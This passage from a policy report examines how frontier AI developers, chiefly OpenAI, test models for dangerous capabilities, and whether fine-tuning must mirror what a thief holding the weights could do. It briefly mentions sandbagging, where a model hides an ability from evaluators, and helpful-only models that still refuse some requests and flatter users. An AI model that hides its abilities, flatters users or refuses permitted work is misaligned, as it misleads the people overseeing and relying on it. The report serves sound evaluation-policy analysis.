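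| OpenAI sells access but keeps the weights | The same | Test a version that rarely refuses, with good scaffolding. The text does not mention fine-tuning |
| The model is still in development | Test before, during and after training | Test a suitable checkpoint if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |

The new text does not settle what OpenAI should do about theft. A thief could fine-tune a model even if OpenAI never meant to release its weights, so if OpenAI's threat model includes thieves, the test should include fine-tuning. If the threat model covers only customers, testing a well-prompted version that doesn't refuse may be enough. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires its security staff to plan for outsiders and employees who might try to get at its models, so it would be consistent to plan for them in capability tests too. But OpenAI makes no commitment to fine-tune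 a model whose weights it intends to keep private.

This gap matters especially for AI that speeds up AI research. When a model reaches the "High" level for that danger, the only safeguard in OpenAI's guidelines is stronger security, so the test result mainly determines how closely OpenAI guards the model's weights.

OpenAI can still choose to fine-tune a model that it plans to keep private. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, may ask for a "deep dive", a more thorough investigation that can involve outside experts or laboratory work. Routine testing relies on automated tests. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it built these tests to keep up with more frequent releases and uses deep dives to check that they measure the right things.

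OpenAI lists twelve changes at the end of the new framework but does not mention that it has dropped the general promise to test fine-tuned versions. The relevant entry describes the change as providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Adler's complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall to see the framework updated. In another post, quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary and thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off, which it did not make clear in its list of changes.

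OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 among the models that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune by November 2025. OpenAI may have privately assessed the effect of customers' fine-tuning, but outsiders can learn little when a company decides that a model is not important enough for a report.

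The gpt-oss study, the fullest published example of the method, followed in August 2025. It was consistent with the narrower rule because OpenAI planned to release the gpt-oss weights. OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, so the 2025 text on fine-tuning may not be final.

### Other developers' policies and reports

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that had published safety policies by 2025. Such policies commonly set capability thresholds, but a threshold doesn't determine which version of a model the company has to test.

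*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, says Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment when a model had improved fourfold on automated tests, or when more than six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated. The time limit makes sense for theft as well, since a thief can apply newer methods to an old copy. These triggers determined when Anthropic tested again, but not whether it fine-tuned the model for the dangerous task. Anthropic has since replaced that policy with version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026.

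A company can also do more than it has promised. Anthropic used fine-tuning in its 2024 tests of Claude 3, although Adler credited only OpenAI with committing to task-specific testing. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety strategy aims to match a bad actor's effort, which comes close to the standard Adler wanted. But the strategy is general and doesn't commit the company to a particular test for each model.

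Published results are also hard to compare. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* examined reports on models from 2024 and found that OpenAI gave results for o1 with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not clearly define the term or report results with safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards.

Adler makes a similar complaint about tools in the Cognitive Revolution interview, saying that companies very rarely describe their scaffolding in enough detail for outsiders to judge how much it affected the score. He compares the situation to Toyota, Honda and Ford each building their own crash-test dummies and reporting different measurements. He would like companies to agree on what to measure and how, and ideally to share their tests. For fine-tuning, they would also have to agree on how much data and computing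 to allow, or a company could get a reassuring score by training very little.

### The cost of testing and the release schedule

Tailored tests require special datasets, training and outside experts. The small experiments described earlier suggest that good data can cost far more than computing. A developer can reuse much of the data to train next year's model, provided that the exercises are still difficult enough and the held-out tasks have stayed secret.

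Time is a more serious constraint. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, but the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine o3. A company that starts collecting data and training a task-specific version shortly before release will probably have to delay the release or cut the test short.

But the release date is too late a deadline for a test about theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes the same argument about models that companies use internally, and recommends earlier testing and better forecasts instead of more testing just before release. A developer could fine-tune a checkpoint months before training ends and improve security while training continues.

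Testing a checkpoint has drawbacks too. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one the company had tested. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. An early checkpoint used for a fine-tuning test may be much weaker than the finished model, so the developer should allow for further improvement and repeat the test if the model's scores from prompting alone rise sharply.

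A developer could also save time by running one thorough test per generation of models and relying on a safety margin for minor updates. OpenAI already has a similar rule. If it has found a model to be below the "High" level, models derived from that one ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think their abilities have increased significantly.

It is hard to decide when a new generation begins. OpenAI trained its reasoning models differently from GPT-4o, so treating them as a new generation would have been sensible, but the only fine-tuning result it mentioned in the o3-mini report was for GPT-4o. The size of the training run is not a reliable guide, since OpenAI notes that it can now sometimes improve a model without a major new run. A change in training method or a large jump in prompted scores would be a better reason to repeat the full test.

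### The danger of making such a model

A developer that fine-tunes its model for a dangerous task may create a version that a thief would want more than the original. It also has to collect training data that could help a thief reproduce that version.

How much danger the test adds depends on what the developer keeps afterward. Someone who can steal the task-specific version can probably also steal the original weights and repeat the training, but a ready-made version saves them time and the work of finding good examples. The developer can reduce this risk by deleting the version after the test and protecting the training data as carefully as the weights. A developer that trains with LoRA can also store the small trained addition separately from the original weights, so that a thief would need both files.

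Using harmless stand-ins reduces the danger further, because a model that has learned to find mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures is less alarming than one trained on instructions for a weapon. A test is less informative, though, when the stand-in is less like the dangerous task. For the most hazardous work, such as designing a new pathogen, a developer could reasonably accept a less informative test and allow a wider safety margin. The case for doing so is much weaker for hacking, where capture-the-flag challenges are already public and companies train on similar tasks for ordinary purposes.

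### Whether a helpful-only model is enough

Fine-tuning would be unnecessary if a helpful-only model with good prompts already showed nearly all of its ability. The small gains from gpt-oss's biology training are some evidence that it does.

However, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that some existing helpful-only models still refuse certain requests and that most are hard to steer, tend to flatter the user and behave inconsistently. A tester could easily mistake these faults for a lack of skill. The researchers reduced them with additional training, so a developer should repair its helpful-only model before relying on the score. Even then, the score may miss a hidden ability, as the sandbagging contest showed.

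A developer has to fine-tune its own model at least once to learn how much prompting misses. If fine-tuning reveals little more than prompting does for each danger, the developer has good reason to rely on prompting until it changes its training methods.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that a small team, however skilled, cannot get as much out of a model as internet users will after its release, and that companies should set their thresholds accordingly. The argument is weaker for a stolen model, unless the thief publishes the weights.

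### Voluntary promises and legal duties

OpenAI could drop its promise without breaking any law because the promise was voluntary. In April 2025, The Decoder reported that no global rules required AI safety testing and that companies had made only voluntary commitments to the American and British authorities. European rules due later that year would require companies to formally evaluate their most powerful models for risks. The EU was also preparing a code of practice on how companies could comply.

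Adler told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025 that the code was the most likely source of legally enforceable rules in the near future. He expected that if it had real force, many companies would lobby against it, decline to sign it or keep some products out of Europe.

For stolen weights, the most important detail in any such rule is whether the tests must match what an attacker with the weights could do. A company can satisfy a general duty to evaluate its models by prompting them, but under this stricter requirement it must either fine-tune the model or explain why fine-tuning would make no difference.

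In the United States, federal policy was moving away from such requirements. CyberScoop reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration had rescinded most of the previous administration's executive orders on AI, and that Republicans in Congress had shown almost no interest in substantial regulation.

Adler supported SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed and that never became law. It would have required developers of very large models to put a safety plan on record. If a model caused a catastrophe, its developer could have been liable for behaving unreasonably, for instance by ignoring its own plan. A company that had promised to test fine-tuned versions and then skipped the tests might have had to defend that decision in court. The bill could also have encouraged companies to promise less.

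Adler has also suggested a minimum testing period for leading models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a company that tests carefully is at a disadvantage if its rivals rush. At OpenAI, he had seen a rival's decision to allow some use of AI without a safeguard become a serious argument for OpenAI to do the same. If every company had to wait, none would fall behind by using the time for fine-tuning tests. Adler describes the idea as "far from a panacea", and a company could still spend the whole period testing its model only with prompts. The rule would also have to specify which attackers the tests should imitate, and whether those attackers have the model's weights.
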